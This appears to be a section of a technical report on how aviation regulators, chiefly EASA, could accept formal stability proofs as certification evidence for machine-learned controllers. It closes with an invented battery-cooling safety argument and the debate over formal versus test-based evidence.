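The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarised what it expects of a system that uses AI. The applicant declares the conditions under which the system is meant to work, called its operational domain, and provides evidence that the system performs its function safely and reliably under those conditions. The amount of evidence should match the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system. EASA also expects explanations that users can understand, a realistic role for the people involved, and attention to ethics. A stability certificate helps only with the evidence of safe and reliable performance.

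For conventional software, engineers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network, so EASA has designed an additional process called learning assurance, which examines the data, the training and the trained model.

Conventional software certification already allows the use of proofs. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main aviation software standard, lets applicants use formal analysis for some objectives they would otherwise meet by testing or review. It requires the analysis to be sound. Under that requirement, an applicant could not rely on a TNODEV result until someone had bounded the error of TNODEV's numerical solver.

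### EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Concept Paper Issue 02, March 2024) contains the most detailed published objectives. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight. The paper covers models that stop learning before approval, and EASA does not accept models that continue to learn in service. The paper excludes reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers.

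The applicant first defines the operational domain of the whole system, including conditions such as weather. A narrower operational design domain then gives the range of each parameter that matters to the learned model. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so the domain does not have to be a box.

This flexibility matters because a certified region is rarely a box. An applicant can limit the declared design domain to the certified set, but the system then needs a runtime monitor and a fallback for states outside it. If the declared domain includes a range of air temperatures, the proof must cover the whole range.

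Issue 02 requires applicants to verify the stability of the trained model throughout the design domain, but it defines stability differently from control theory. Two inputs x and x′ that are close together must give outputs that are close together:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

EASA's definition of stability does not involve time. The learned law dx/dt = +0.01x from the first section gives a one-second prediction of about 1.01x, so inputs less than 0.01 apart give predictions less than 0.011 apart. The prediction is stable in this sense, although the state grows without limit if the model keeps running.

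A controller can also stabilize a system and still fail EASA's test. Suppose a controller moves a state towards zero at a speed of 1 from either side. Every state reaches zero, but the controller's output jumps from +1 to −1 as its input crosses zero, so it fails the test for any ε below 2. An applicant therefore cannot submit a Lyapunov function as evidence for this objective. A proven limit L on how steeply the network's output can vary would be suitable, because δ = ε/L then works everywhere in the domain.

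A Lyapunov function or an invariant set fits better under the objectives on requirements. If "the temperature never exceeds 55 °C" is a written safety requirement, a proof of invariance is evidence that the design meets it. However, that requirement concerns the controller and the equipment together, so much of the argument belongs at the system level. For the trained model, Issue 02 recommends requirements-based tests but does not specify when a proof may replace them.

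Robustness is a separate objective that covers unusual conditions within the domain, inputs from outside it and inputs chosen to cause errors. EASA calls formal methods "promising" for this objective but says they appear limited to local evaluations, such as a proof about small changes to one image. That was a fair description of image recognition in 2024, but it is too pessimistic for models with few inputs. For example, Mathiesen and colleagues bounded the error of several networks over whole regions, including a network with seven inputs.

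EASA expects more of formal methods after training, when engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware. The applicant must list the properties that the conversion should preserve and verify that it does. In Issue 02, EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. Repeating the accuracy test may not be enough, because it would hardly have detected the rounding errors in Murray's altered network.

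The paper also asks for a generalisation bound, which limits the difference between a model's average error in development and its average error in operation. A classical formula, for a model family of complexity d trained on N examples, gives

gap < √((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/p)) / N)

with a probability of at least 1 − p. With d = 10,000, a million examples and p = 0.01, the bound is 0.23, so a model with a 1 per cent error rate in training might have one as high as 24 per cent in service. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and suggests bounds based on a large separate test set instead. Either way, the result concerns average error, so it cannot replace a stability proof.

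The test data should normally include real measurements, but a surrogate model, which imitates a more complicated one, may be tested entirely on data from a high-fidelity simulator. A PINN or neural ODE that replaces a slow simulator could qualify for this exception, though the applicant would still need separate evidence that the simulator matches the aircraft.

Issue 02 describes objectives and possible ways to meet them, but is not binding. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods applicants should use to meet EASA's objectives. An applicant with a stability certificate therefore has to negotiate what the certificate counts as evidence for.

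### Rules and standards in preparation

EASA is turning the concept paper into regulation. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into a general framework, material on how to comply with it, and adaptations for individual areas of aviation. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's summary, the proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

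*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had said it was due in 2026, but it had not yet been published by September.

EASA (2026) released a draft of Concept Paper Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which can operate with little or no human intervention. These additions matter for learned controllers, many of which use reinforcement learning or act too quickly for a person to intervene.

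In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours introducing AI step by step and distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. The FAA also works with EASA and, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, was a member of the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reported that the two agencies' leaders will meet regularly to track routes to certification and flight deck automation.

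Both agencies follow the work of a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee, formed in 2019, is writing a standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. By June 2026, the target had moved to the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on using Linux in safety-related systems.

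EASA has also studied formal methods, in a 2023 report with the aerospace company Collins Aerospace called *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Its main example was a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Among other properties, the estimate should not change much when the input changes slightly, and it should not rise as signs of wear increase. Both properties concern inputs and outputs, so the example is closer to EASA's definition of stability than to Lyapunov's.

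EASA can approve AI systems before the final rules are in place. Its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023 reports that the agency was already using its concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, requirements written for a technology that existing rules do not cover. Dubois named a system that warns pilots of a possible runway overrun as a likely first approval in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, followed by one that detects other aircraft.

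EASA's September 2026 summary mentions no approval that relied on a stability certificate for a learned model. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the summary is short and does not list individual approvals. But an applicant should not assume there is a precedent.

### Road vehicles, machinery and the AI Act

Road vehicles have a separate set of standards. ELISA lists ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on AI in road vehicles, and ISO 22440, a draft standard on AI and functional safety with an appendix on qualifying AI tools. An older standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. This kind of hazard remains when a certificate is correct but the region it covers is too small.

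In the EU, an authority approves each type of car before it is sold. In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, so no authority has to accept a stability proof before the car reaches the road.

The EU's AI Act adds general duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness, but it does not require mathematical proofs. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

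Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, so the duties reach aircraft systems through EASA's rules rather than directly under either deadline. Industrial machinery now follows a similar route. Ståhl and Romani (2026) report in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the directly applicable regime, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to move the safeguards into machinery law. They worry that workers will lack protection in the meantime, because standards cannot replace legal duties.

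### An example argument for a battery controller

This invented example shows how a certificate could support a claim about a machine. An electric aircraft's battery must stay below 60 °C. A neural network reads the temperature and sets the speed of a coolant pump, and the pilot can override it. A neural ODE fitted to test data predicts how fast the battery warms or cools. The declared domain covers outside temperatures from −20 to 40 °C and electrical loads up to 100 kilowatts.

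The engineers want to show that the battery never exceeds 55 °C if it starts below that temperature. They use the boundary test for an invariant set, so they have to show that the battery is always cooling when it reaches 55 °C.

1. **Allow for bad readings.** The sensor can be wrong by 1 °C, and the pump responds up to three seconds late. The temperature can change by at most 2 °C a minute, or 0.1 °C in three seconds. At a true temperature of 55 °C, the pump may therefore be responding to any reading from 53.9 to 56.1 °C.

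2. **Bound the learned rate.** An interval program checks all of these readings together with every declared load and outside temperature. It proves that the learned rate of change at 55 °C is at most −0.30 °C per minute.

3. **Subtract what the model leaves out.** Tests and physical limits support a model error of at most 0.10 °C per minute. Wear in the cooling system between inspections can add another 0.15.

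The physical rate at 55 °C is then at most

−0.30 + 0.10 + 0.15 = −0.05 °C per minute

The battery is still cooling, so it cannot pass 55 °C. If wear could add 0.25 instead, the result would be +0.05 and the argument would fail, although the theorem about the learned model would still be correct.

A monitor provides a backup in case one of these assumptions is wrong. It has its own sensor, also accurate to within 1 °C, and cuts the electrical load when the reading passes 56 °C. The true temperature is then at most 57 °C. If cutting the load takes no more than a minute, including the delay in measurement, the battery reaches at most 59 °C. This assumes that the battery warms by at most 2 °C a minute even when the pump has stopped.

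| Claim | Certificate or test | Assumption left over |
|---|---|---|
| The modelled battery stays at or below 55 °C | Interval proof at the 55 °C boundary | Flights stay within the declared loads and outside temperatures |
| The temperature settles within 2 °C of its target | Lyapunov function with the model error included | Load and outside temperature stay steady for long enough |
| The aircraft's computer runs the controller and any solver as verified | Proof about the computed steps, including rounding, and tests on the aircraft's hardware | The compiler, processor and pump drive meet their specifications |
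| The learned model is close to the physical battery | Measurements on new and worn batteries, with a justified limit on changes between them | Production batteries behave like the tested ones |
| The monitor acts in time | Timing analysis and tests with deliberate faults | The two sensors do not fail together, and the aircraft can fly safely on reduced power |

The assumptions in the last column need separate evidence. Manufacturing checks can support the claim that production batteries resemble the tested ones, and inspections can keep wear within its limit. The aircraft's safety assessment has to show that a sudden loss of battery power is acceptable, because otherwise the monitor replaces one hazard with another.

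Reviewers also have to decide how far to trust the interval program. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. The same reasoning could apply to a verifier that is not AI. If a small, separate program checks each proof, the applicant might need to qualify only the checker.

### The dispute over formal evidence

Supporters of formal evidence point out that testing cannot cover rare cases. Aviation guidance sets a target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand computers running simulations a thousand times faster than real time could finish in about four months, but the result would apply only to the simulator and the mix of conditions chosen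 for the runs. For conventional software, authorities rely largely on the development process instead of asking for such a demonstration, but this is harder to do when training has produced the behaviour.

Experiments on learned models support this view. Testing could easily have missed the residual peak that Eiras and colleagues found in a PINN, or the cycles that Cyranka and colleagues proved exist in controllers with good average scores.

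Critics reply that proofs cover small models and narrow specifications, and that accidents usually have causes the proofs don't cover. The battery argument assumes that the whole battery has one temperature. A damaged cell could reach 80 °C while the sensor reads 45 °C, and every proof in the table would still be correct. Ståhl and Romani describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, a failure that a stability proof for the brakes would not prevent. The fault could lie in the sensors or the training data, and the forklift keeps no record that would show which.

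The objection about size is strongest for systems that interpret camera images, which have thousands of inputs. It is weaker for a controller with two or three state variables, where programs can already check whole regions. It becomes stronger again at around six state variables, where Li and colleagues could not complete most of their formal proofs.

A stability certificate covers only the conditions in its specification, and larger models and faster verifiers will not fix an incomplete specification. Huang and colleagues could prove that their Segway controller tolerates changed physical parameters only after somebody recognised that the parameters could vary. That knowledge comes from tests, maintenance records and accident reports.

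For the battery, the proof could sensibly cover the many combinations of reading, load and outside temperature. Engineers could then spend more of their test time on damaged cells, worn pumps and faulty sensors. Issue 02 leaves open whether an applicant who supplies a proof may test fewer of these combinations.
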